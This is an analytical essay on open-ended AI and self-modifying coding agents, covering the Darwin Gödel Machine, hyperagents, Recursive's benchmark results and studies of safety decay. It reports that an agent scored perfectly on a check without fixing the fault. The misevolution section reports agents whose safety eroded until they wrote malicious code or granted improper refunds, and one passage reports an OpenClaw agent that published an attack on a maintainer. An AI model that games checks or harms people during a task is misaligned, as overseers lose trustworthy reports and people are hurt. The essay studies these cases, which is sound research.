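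The best defense of the conceptual argument is to treat the AI as its own observer, which the definition allows. If the AI's discoveries build on one another, earlier ones should help it predict later ones, so they could be both novel and learnable to it. But this version of the argument no longer implies that people could follow what the AI does. It also makes the conclusion less informative, because even a random walk is open-ended to a suitable observer.

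### The engineering argument

The engineering argument is about how developers could build superhuman AI. Its steps are:

1. Foundation models learn mainly from fixed collections of human data, and high-quality text and images may soon run out.
2. Training ever larger models on such data "will soon plateau", short of superhuman AI.
3. Discovery is a skill that requires experience, because an inventor has to keep adapting to what already exists and to what observers have come to expect.
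4. People seldom record fully how ideas and inventions came about, so existing data are a poor way to teach this skill.
5. A system that is to become superhuman must therefore produce new data, by forming hypotheses, testing them and choosing what to learn next.

Hughes and colleagues base their approach on the scientific method and suggest four overlapping ways to apply it to foundation models: reinforcement learning, models that evaluate and improve their own work, automatically generated tasks, and evolutionary search.

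They also concede that a sufficient dataset is possible in principle, since everything a superhuman AI learned from would add up to some collection of data. But they claim that nobody could efficiently gather it in advance. The argument therefore concerns the fastest route to superhuman AI, which is a weaker claim than the word "essential" in the title suggests.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reach a similar conclusion. They are both prominent researchers in reinforcement learning. In their view, human data have given AI broad competence but cannot contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Nor would a fixed method of generating artificial data help for long, because the agent would soon outgrow it. They expect future agents to differ from chatbots in four ways:

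- They will learn continuously over months or years, not only within short conversations.
- They will act on the world and observe it directly, for example by operating laboratory equipment.
- Their rewards will come from measured results, not from a person's opinion of a proposed action.
- They will develop ways of reasoning that do not imitate human thought.

The change in rewards matters most for surpassing people. If an expert scores each proposal before anyone tries it, the agent cannot learn a strategy whose value the expert fails to see. An agent designing materials could instead be rewarded for the measured strength of each material. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about reasoning. An AI trained to imitate the thinking of 300 years ago might have explained physical events with Newton's mechanics, and it would have needed experiments to go further.

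Silver and Sutton state that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures. They offer better evidence that learning from experience works. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, was the first to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, with a formal proof system to check its attempts. Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers reported that a language model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when they rewarded it appropriately instead of showing it how to solve each problem.

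### What AlphaProof's success supports

AlphaProof learned from both human proofs and its own, and Silver and Sutton report that it did better than approaches based mainly on human data. This supports the claim that experience can take an AI further than human examples alone, at least in mathematics, where a proof system can check each attempt.

Hughes and colleagues predicted that AI trained only on passively collected data would plateau. AI has continued to improve since then, but this does not refute the prediction, because reinforcement learning has added another source of improvement. AlphaProof's success does not confirm the prediction either, since it does not show what larger models trained only on human data could achieve. A direct test would be to train ever larger models on human data alone and see whether their abilities stopped improving.

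Whether AlphaProof's success supports open-endedness depends on how broadly one uses the term. Hughes and colleagues use it broadly enough to count AlphaGo as open-ended, and in that sense AlphaProof might qualify too, at least while it was improving. But in this sense, the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended adds little to the claim that it must learn from experience.

In a narrower sense, an open-ended system also invents new problems, as POET and OMNI-EPIC do. AlphaProof's success is not evidence that superhuman performance requires this. People set the Olympiad's problems, and a formal proof system can check proofs. Learning from experience on problems that people supply could explain the success just as well as training that generates new problems.

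The case for inventing problems is stronger in the longer term, because learning from experience can level off too. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* gives a limit on how much an agent can learn in a simple case, where it chooses how much weight to put on each of several unknown quantities and its reward is the weighted sum plus random noise. Suppose there are ten independent quantities, each with a variance of 1, the noise has the same variance, and the sum of the squared weights cannot exceed 1. The agent can then gain at most about 51 bits of information in 1,000 tries and about 100 bits in a million, so a thousand times as much experience only roughly doubles the limit. Once an agent has learned most of what it can from its environment, someone or something has to supply a richer one.

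### Is optimising a stated goal enough?

Others think that AI could become highly capable by pursuing a specified goal. One version of this view is the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which Silver, Sutton and two co-authors proposed in 2021. As Silver and Sutton summarise it, maximising a single reward very effectively may be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence, because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complex environment.

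AlphaProof fits this view. It learned to solve new and difficult problems by pursuing the precise goal of finding proofs that the proof system would accept. This is some evidence against a strong form of the stepping-stone argument, that fixing an ambitious goal in advance usually prevents people from reaching it. A defender could answer that AlphaProof relied on mathematics that people had developed for many other purposes. Even if so, that would show only that someone has to collect stepping stones, not that the AI itself must search without a goal.

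The reward-is-enough hypothesis still requires variety, because it assumes an environment complex enough to demand many skills. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered games and simulations with exact rewards but did not progress to real problems with many vaguely defined rewards. The real world may be complex enough, partly because people keep changing it. In that case, the environment would be open-ended even if the agent's goal was not.

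Silver and Sutton also doubt that a single fixed reward would produce an AI that does what different users want. They suggest a second neural network that sets the reward to suit each user. If someone asks for help getting fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, then adjust it based on how satisfied the user is. This is a possible route to superhuman AI that depends on experience but takes new goals from users, so the AI would not need to propose its own as it does in systems such as OMNI-EPIC.

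Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in adjustable rewards. If an AI told to make paperclips began to cause concern, its reward could change before it had used up the world's resources. But this works only if people notice the problem in time and the system responds correctly, and Silver and Sutton concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. They also expect some risks to grow. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that reason in unfamiliar ways may be harder to interpret. Slow real-world experiments, such as drug trials, might limit how fast AI improves itself, but this would help less in mathematics and software, where a computer can often test a result in seconds.

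### Situations that nobody foresaw

Another argument for open-endedness is that superhuman AI must cope with events its designers did not anticipate. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, base this argument on a distinction the economist Frank Knight made in 1921 between risk and what is now called Knightian uncertainty. Risk can be expressed as probabilities, as with dice, while Knightian uncertainty cannot. For example, before the wheel existed, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention without first having the idea of a wheel.

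Lehman and colleagues argue that the mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out this kind of uncertainty. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $R_1$, $R_2$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps later counts for about one 23,000th as much as an immediate one, so the agent is almost indifferent to a disaster that far ahead. Most methods also assume that the world will stay as it was in training, and that each attempt at a task is separate from the next. A robot trained in this way might wear out its motors to finish slightly sooner, because the damage matters only in later attempts.

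More training data does not fully solve the problem. Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their size and thickness. A neural network might classify an unfamiliar mushroom as edible because it resembles several edible kinds. The sensible choice is to leave it alone, because it is new and a mistake could be fatal.

Some species do well in places unlike those where they evolved, even though evolution involves no forecasting. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and spread rapidly. Lehman and colleagues attribute this robustness to four features of evolution. It produces many ways of surviving, and those that fail die out over time. Each species creates new problems for the others, and any part of an organism can evolve, including how it learns. In machine learning,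 by contrast, developers mostly try to anticipate future problems and train a single system on them.

The comparison makes evolution look somewhat better than it is, because invasive species are the ones that succeeded. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which died out after more than 200 million years. Life as a whole can survive the loss of a species, but an AI developer could not let dangerous systems fail in the real world to see which ones lasted. The failures would have to happen in a simulation, which someone would have to design so that it could produce events they had not thought of.

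Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman thought it reasonable to treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues answer that nobody can assign a probability to something they have no concept of, and that some policies still work better than others when the unexpected happens. An aircraft that carries spare fuel, for example, can cope with many emergencies that nobody planned for.

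Their argument also applies to how developers train chatbots. A reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer, may give too low a score to a correct answer that is unlike any in its training data. If so, training would discourage the originality that superhuman AI needs. Lehman and colleagues propose an experiment to check this but do not report running it.

They also accept that large models work well in many real situations, apparently because the training data cover so many similar cases. They know of no open-endedness research that has tackled Knightian uncertainty directly. Most experiments have involved one or a few agents doing short tasks in fairly simple worlds. They also discuss other remedies, such as revising the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Their argument is a reason to try open-ended training, but it does not show that superhuman AI requires it.

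### Two networks that draw the same picture

Kumar and colleagues asked whether an open-ended search also produces better-organised networks than training towards a goal. Their study used Picbreeder's Skull. The experiment had four steps:

1. They rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computes.
2. They made a second network with the same layout but random connection strengths, and trained it to reproduce the colour of every pixel. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections to reduce the error. The two images became effectively identical.
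3. They looked inside both networks. Each network turns a pixel's position into a colour, so every unit inside it also has a value at every position, and they could display that unit as a picture.
4. They changed one connection at a time and watched what happened to the skull.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted through the later ones, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and the 12 layers before it contained irregular patterns that looked little like a skull. Changing a single connection in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while such changes in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

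Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, such as drawing each side of the face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They suspect large models have the same problem, which could make it harder for these models to learn new things or be creative where training data are scarce, including at the edge of human knowledge. If they are right, a model could match people on every existing test and still be poor at going beyond what people already know.

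They think the difference comes from the order in which features were discovered. Symmetry appeared early in the Skull's ancestry, long before anything that looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent trained its network directly on the finished picture, so nothing favored learning symmetry first. They found similar differences with two other Picbreeder images, and also when the trained network used a more common type of unit.

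However, the experiment changed more than whether there was a goal. Picbreeder used NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds to them, whereas gradient descent started with the full layout. Woolley and Stanley's earlier study offers some evidence that NEAT was not the main cause, because NEAT also produced unnecessarily large networks when it had a target image. But Picbreeder's users may have favoured symmetrical images because people find them attractive, so human taste may explain the result rather than the lack of a goal.

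Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI agents that could judge images. The agents kept returning to similar images and made smaller conceptual leaps than people had, although giving them different personalities increased the variety. When the researchers altered the underlying networks, a skull the agents had evolved still changed more smoothly than one produced by gradient descent. So people do not have to make the choices themselves, but the agents may have learned human taste from their training data.

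It is also unclear how far the findings apply to language models. A network trained to draw only one skull gains nothing from representing the symmetry of skulls in general. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a better-organised network, and they leave that experiment to others.

They also looked for signs of the problem in language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but could not do the same with the words in a sentence. These failures are consistent with fractured knowledge, but they are not direct evidence of how the models work inside. Kumar and colleagues argue that a model could stop making such errors and still be fractured,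 like the network trained to produce the skull image. If so, better test results cannot refute their hypothesis, and researchers will have to examine the networks themselves.

To repeat the full comparison on language models, Kumar and colleagues would also need a language model developed through open-ended search. In 2025, they knew of no established way to combine such a search with gradient descent at the scale of language models.

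## From 2025: agents that rewrite their own code

Developers can also use evolutionary search to improve a language-model system without changing the model's parameters. A coding agent consists of a language model and surrounding program code that gives the model instructions, carries out its commands and determines when to stop. A good enough coding agent can rewrite this code. Researchers call an agent self-modifying if it changes its own code, instructions or memory and keeps the changes.

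The idea is older than language models. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has proved the new version will do better. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build one until powerful language-model agents arrived. The obstacle is proving that a change will help. For example, a tool for running tests seems certain to help a coding agent, but it may confuse one whose model works differently.

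### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays files and overwrites them whole. The system then works as follows:

1. It tests the starting agent on a set of programming tasks and puts it in an archive with its score.
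2. It picks a few agents from the archive as parents.
3. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
4. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more.
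6. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this cycle until the system had produced 80 new agents. The cycle never changed the language model inside the agents, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the work.

The choice of parent decides whether weak agents can serve as stepping stones. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

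$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 22% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 58% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 20% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system has already tried nine changes to it, so the much weaker Agent C has almost the same chance of being selected. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus. It depends on how often the system has built on an agent, whereas novelty search measures how much an agent differs from the others.

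### Results with and without the archive

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and they used a version from which people had removed the unsolvable tasks. Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

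They also ran reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot figures below come from a smaller set of tasks, so they differ slightly from the full results.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

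Without an archive, the search barely improved on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot, because one bad change held back all later versions. Always building on the best agent worked better, but not as well as sometimes building on weaker ones. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. This is good evidence for stepping stones, from a search that had a clear objective. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably does not explain the differences on that benchmark.

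To test whether self-modification itself matters, one version had the starting agent make all the changes. Its early gains soon tapered off, and only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The full system's improved agents were apparently better at changing code, including their own, without breaking it.

The changes included an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single passage, and a procedure in which the agent attempted a task several times and a model chose the best attempt. Many of the changes also helped agents built on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent had the same advantage only with the model used in the search. With two other models, it was ahead by little more than one percentage point.

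A run of the full system on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the two main reduced versions cost about $10,000, so the full system had a larger budget as well as a better method. Part of the extra cost was probably because more of its agents passed the first ten tasks and went on to the longer tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate code around them on current benchmarks, so this kind of search may gain less from them on the same tasks.

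### Precautions and a misleading score

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and stopped any run that exceeded a time limit. Agents could modify only their own Python code. The archive recorded the ancestry of each agent, so people could trace every change. The group monitored the changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

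The model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task, so in principle it could have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the records and found no sign of this, and the gains on other benchmarks and models also make it less likely.

In a separate experiment on false reports of tool use, one agent got a perfect score on a check without fixing the underlying fault. People noticed because they examined the code behind the score. This kind of review takes more effort as the number of agents and changes grows.

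### Open-ended search or a fixed score?

Zhang and colleagues describe the search as open-ended and cite the 2024 definition, but they did not test the system against it. A test would require choosing an observer and measuring how well it predicts later agents. The system plausibly meets the learnability requirement, since a programmer who has read the code of 40 agents should predict the next one better than one who has read ten. Whether it meets the novelty requirement is less certain, because later agents might become harder to predict only because small differences accumulate, as in a random walk.

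In practice, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a directed search that keeps an unusual number of weaker agents in its archive. People chose the tasks, and no agent can score more than 100%. Python can express any program a computer can run, but selection favours only programs that do well on those tasks. Zhang and colleagues similarly write that "true open-ended processes" would also change the tasks.

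The same distinction applies to two well-known systems from this period that do not rewrite themselves. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the approach of FunSearch from single functions to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice requires. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to programs, and it sped up part of the training of those models, cutting their training time by about 1%. That is a small step towards self-improvement, but AlphaEvolve is still a directed search, because a person has to supply each problem and an automatic scorer.

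The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and university researchers, has a less definite goal. It proposes ideas in machine learning, runs experiments and writes papers about the results. In 2025 the group submitted three papers by the system's second version to a workshop, with the organisers' consent, and one received scores high enough for acceptance. A growing series of papers is the kind of output Hughes and colleagues had in mind when they used a research laboratory as their example, but a single acceptable paper is no evidence that later papers build on earlier ones or stay surprising.

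### Changing the method of improvement

Several projects have extended the Darwin Gödel Machine. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. It also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which creates new tools for itself while working on a task. In all these systems, part of the improvement process stays fixed.

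The fixed part of the Darwin Gödel Machine includes the step that reads a failed task and proposes a change. The system can still get better at improving itself, because its tasks and its self-modifications both involve programming. Getting better at a different skill, such as writing poetry, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The archive works much as before.

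Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two tasks at once. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The robot's goal was to walk forward during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives the median test score over five runs of 100 rounds.

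| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent failed because it did not answer in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. The comparison with the older system, after people had adapted it to each task, is more informative. Hyperagents did slightly better on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

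Hyperagents made gains in programming similar to the original's, although they were not designed specifically for it. Their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

The most important experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents developed on tasks involving papers and robots a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it make 50 new task agents. The median improvement in accuracy was 0.630 with the transferred hyperagents and zero with the original hyperagent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The improvement came mostly from the transferred method of improving agents rather than from skill at the earlier tasks.

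This method included practices that the agents had invented. One hyperagent wrote code to record scores and check whether they were rising. Another kept notes, and in one it recorded that a recent version had become far too lenient and accepted 94% of the papers. Later versions consulted these notes before making changes.

The advantage shrank over a longer run. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 on mathematics grading and those that started from scratch reached 0.610. That difference was not significant either. Experience with other tasks seems to have saved time without clearly raising the final result. Starting from an expert-designed grader, the system improved accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, which is a more realistic measure of what it can add to work that is already good.

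*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls hyperagents and a related system, Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended systems". But in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Their tasks and evaluation method never changed, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing parents was fixed too. They suggest generating new tasks as the self-modifying agents improve, as POET and OMNI-EPIC do when training agents.

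*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that as these systems become more open-ended, it becomes harder to control whether they keep improving or get worse. Zhang and colleagues kept the outer parts fixed partly for stability and safety. They also hid the test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that an agent can still exploit the scores it sees during the search.

### From research programme to company

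In May 2026, several leading researchers in the field launched a company, Recursive, to try to build such systems commercially. It had $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, Google's venture capital arm, was one of the lead investors. Recursive's chief executive is Richard Socher, who had founded the chatbot company You.com. The seven other co-founders listed in GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* include Tim Rocktäschel, who helped write the 2024 definition and *Rainbow Teaming*, and Jeff Clune, who worked on POET, OMNI and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

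In its launch statement, Recursive bases its business plan on the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that the company expects the fastest path to superintelligence to be AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". It plans to automate AI research first and other sciences later. According to Amazon (2026), Recursive agreed in July to a $410 million deal to run its research system on Amazon's computers.

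In *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (Brandom, 2026), Socher said that nobody had yet achieved recursive self-improvement. In his view, asking an AI to make something else better, such as a letter or another machine learning system, is "just improvement". Improvement becomes recursive only when the AI automates the whole process of having, implementing and testing research ideas, and applies this process to itself.

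Socher uses "open-ended" more loosely than the 2024 definition does. Asked whether the term had a technical meaning, Socher gave the example of Genie 3, which can create any world that a user describes. The definition rules out a model trained once on fixed data, however broad its output. Users could keep Genie 3 open-ended by inventing new requests, but the open-endedness would then come from them. Socher's other examples, biological evolution and two AI systems that keep adapting to each other, fit the definition better.

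### Recursive's results on three benchmarks

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) presented the company's first results on June 11. The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. It pursues many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Before counting a result as progress, it checks whether the result could come from random variation or from exploiting the scoring.

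| Benchmark | Goal | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | train the best small language model in five minutes on one processor (lower is better) | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | make 235 short programs for graphics processors run faster (1.0 is the estimated limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

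Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text. The first two results are each about 3% better than the previous best, and the third closes 18% of the gap to the estimated limit. These margins are small, but the competition was strong. Dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had worked on the NanoChat task, and the NanoGPT record came from a two-year-old contest.

Recursive also ran its system on NanoChat starting from a much simpler design. The system improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. The company cautions that its language models may already have learned techniques that others had published, so the system did not necessarily discover its improvements independently.

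All three benchmarks have a fixed goal and a precise score. Recursive chose them partly because clear scores make experiments quick to judge and cheating easier to detect. The results are therefore evidence that automated research can succeed at directed search, but they don't show how much the open-ended parts of the system contributed. Measuring that would take a comparison like the one Zhang and colleagues made when they removed the archive.

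These results also fall short of recursive self-improvement by Socher's own standard, because the system improved small models and short programs rather than itself. The talk summary in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026) makes the same distinction between truly self-improving research systems and short optimisation runs on NanoChat.

The methods may not carry over to larger models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 language models worked alone on a version of the NanoGPT task, some for up to eight days. Prime Intellect is not convinced that techniques found in such a contest would work at scale or that developers would use them in real training. It also says the field still lacks convincing ways to evaluate autonomous research.

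### Is self-improvement speeding up?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from September 2026, notes that a system could improve itself for a long time without getting faster at it. Repeated optimisation is also not enough to count as recursive improvement, because an improvement has to increase the system's ability to make further ones. The survey concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that existing studies do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

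The hyperagent experiments fit this conclusion well. The transferred meta agents were better at making improvements, but after 200 rounds they had no clear lead. Recursive's results do not change the conclusion, because they compare final scores and do not measure whether each round of research made the next more productive.

Newer evidence shows acceleration, but at a company rather than in a program that rewrites itself. In November 2026, the evaluator METR published a report on Anthropic that Anthropic had commissioned. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they would have in about two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty.

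Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate, because Anthropic had METR remove the most useful evidence from the published report. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) also notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing rapid progress. Still, invertedpassion argues that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way, since AI models help build their successors.

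If METR's estimate is right, AI can speed up AI development considerably while people still direct the research. That weakens the case that self-improvement requires open-ended algorithms. The estimate doesn't show whether such algorithms would speed up development further, or whether progress would continue if people stopped choosing the problems.

### Measured changes in safety

Self-modification can also change behaviour that nobody is measuring. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that if the benchmarks leave out safety, misalignment could grow from one generation of agents to the next. Their own benchmarks measured programming and did not test whether agents refused harmful requests. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* that Socher dismisses catastrophe scenarios as science fiction.

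*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures agents' safety before and after the agents change themselves. It examines changes to an agent's memory, workflow, model and tools, and uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm.

To test the effect of memory, Shao and colleagues used an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model. The agent worked through SWE-bench three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for malicious code, with and without these notes in its prompt. To test the effect of workflow, they ran a 20-round search that rearranged the steps an agent based on another Qwen model used to solve programming tasks. In both cases, they also tried adding a short instruction as a remedy.

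| Agent | Refused | Produced the harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: before | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Memory: after | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Memory: after, told to treat notes only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: before | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Workflow: after | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Workflow: after, told to consider safety | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The agents had practised only on ordinary programming tasks. In the memory experiment, the model's parameters did not change, so the notes alone made the difference. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points but successful attacks rose by only 20, so the agent often failed to produce the harmful code even when it did not refuse. Part of the effect might come from having advice about completing programming tasks in the prompt, whether or not the agent wrote it.

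The workflow agent was already unsafe before the search, so this experiment shows a weak safeguard becoming weaker. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless. But the combining step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was malicious. The added instructions helped in both experiments but did not restore the original level of safety in either.

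Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained on tasks they had generated themselves, which is closer to the self-generated curricula of open-ended learning. In a system called Absolute Zero, one model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. Safety scores fell in every model they tested. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, and the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Some of these models started as base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as assistants, so the size of the decline may differ in a finished product.

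Memory can also change an agent's behavior suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely until about the sixtieth. After granting an unreasonable refund and receiving a high rating, it began to offer refunds too readily. In a related test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of memories in which a bad shortcut had earned good ratings. Leading models followed the shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so this figure measures how vulnerable the models are, not how often the problem would arise in normal use.

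The experiments on tools are less informative about change over time because there was no earlier, safer state to compare the agents with. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it for another acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This shows that agents write insecure tools and reuse them carelessly.

None of these agents was open-ended in the formal sense, since most were improving at a fixed kind of task. The results matter for open-ended systems because an agent needed only to keep changes that helped with its work, while nobody checked their other effects, for the damage to occur without an unusual goal or a harmful example.

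Stories about OpenClaw are much weaker evidence. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became popular in early 2026, keeps its memory and instructions in files that it can edit. In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, reported that an OpenClaw agent had published an article attacking him after he rejected its code. The incident shows that such an agent can harm someone without being asked to. But it cannot show that self-modification was the cause, because an agent's owner can also write its instructions, and one incident is not enough to compare rates of harm before and after the agent changed its files.

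## From 2025: whether open-ended systems are unpredictable by design

*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot give an open-ended system, such as a self-modifying agent, final safety approval by testing it before use, because the system will later produce artifacts unlike those they tested. The paper also argues that open-ended AI needs safety research of its own before it is widely deployed.

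### The certification argument

The argument starts from the novelty condition in the 2024 definition, which requires that a system's artifacts become ever harder to predict for an observer whose knowledge is frozen at some moment. Sheth and colleagues reason that people cannot judge the danger of artifacts they cannot foresee. They imagine a system that makes a series of scientific discoveries. Most may be harmless, but one could help someone make a dangerous biological agent, and nobody can tell at the start which discoveries the system will make.

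To make this precise, they write $h(A_{t'})$ for the harm done by a later artifact and $M_t$ for what the observer has learned by time $t$. The estimated risk is the harm the observer expects:

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if the artifact at some later time $t'$ meets this threshold but the one at a still later time $t^*$ does not:

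$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_{t^*})$$

Suppose harm means an accident and the threshold is a 1% chance of one. If the observer estimates a 0.5% chance of an accident from next week's artifact and a 3% chance from next year's, certification has failed.

This formula describes a milder problem than the argument requires. The observer makes both estimates at time $t$, so it already knows that the later artifact is too risky and can limit its approval to the earlier one. The dangerous case is when the observer wrongly approves the later artifact too. An observer with perfect memory and perfectly calibrated estimates should not expect this, because its estimate today is the average of the estimates it might hold later. Real observers can be badly wrong when they lack a concept of the danger, which is the kind of uncertainty that Lehman and colleagues took from Frank Knight.

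The formula also has no term for novelty. An ageing bridge meets the condition because its risk of collapse rises every year, though rusting is not novel. Conversely, a system could produce novel artifacts forever without any of them exceeding the threshold. Harm does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also depends on human values. Sheth and colleagues concede the same about failures of alignment.

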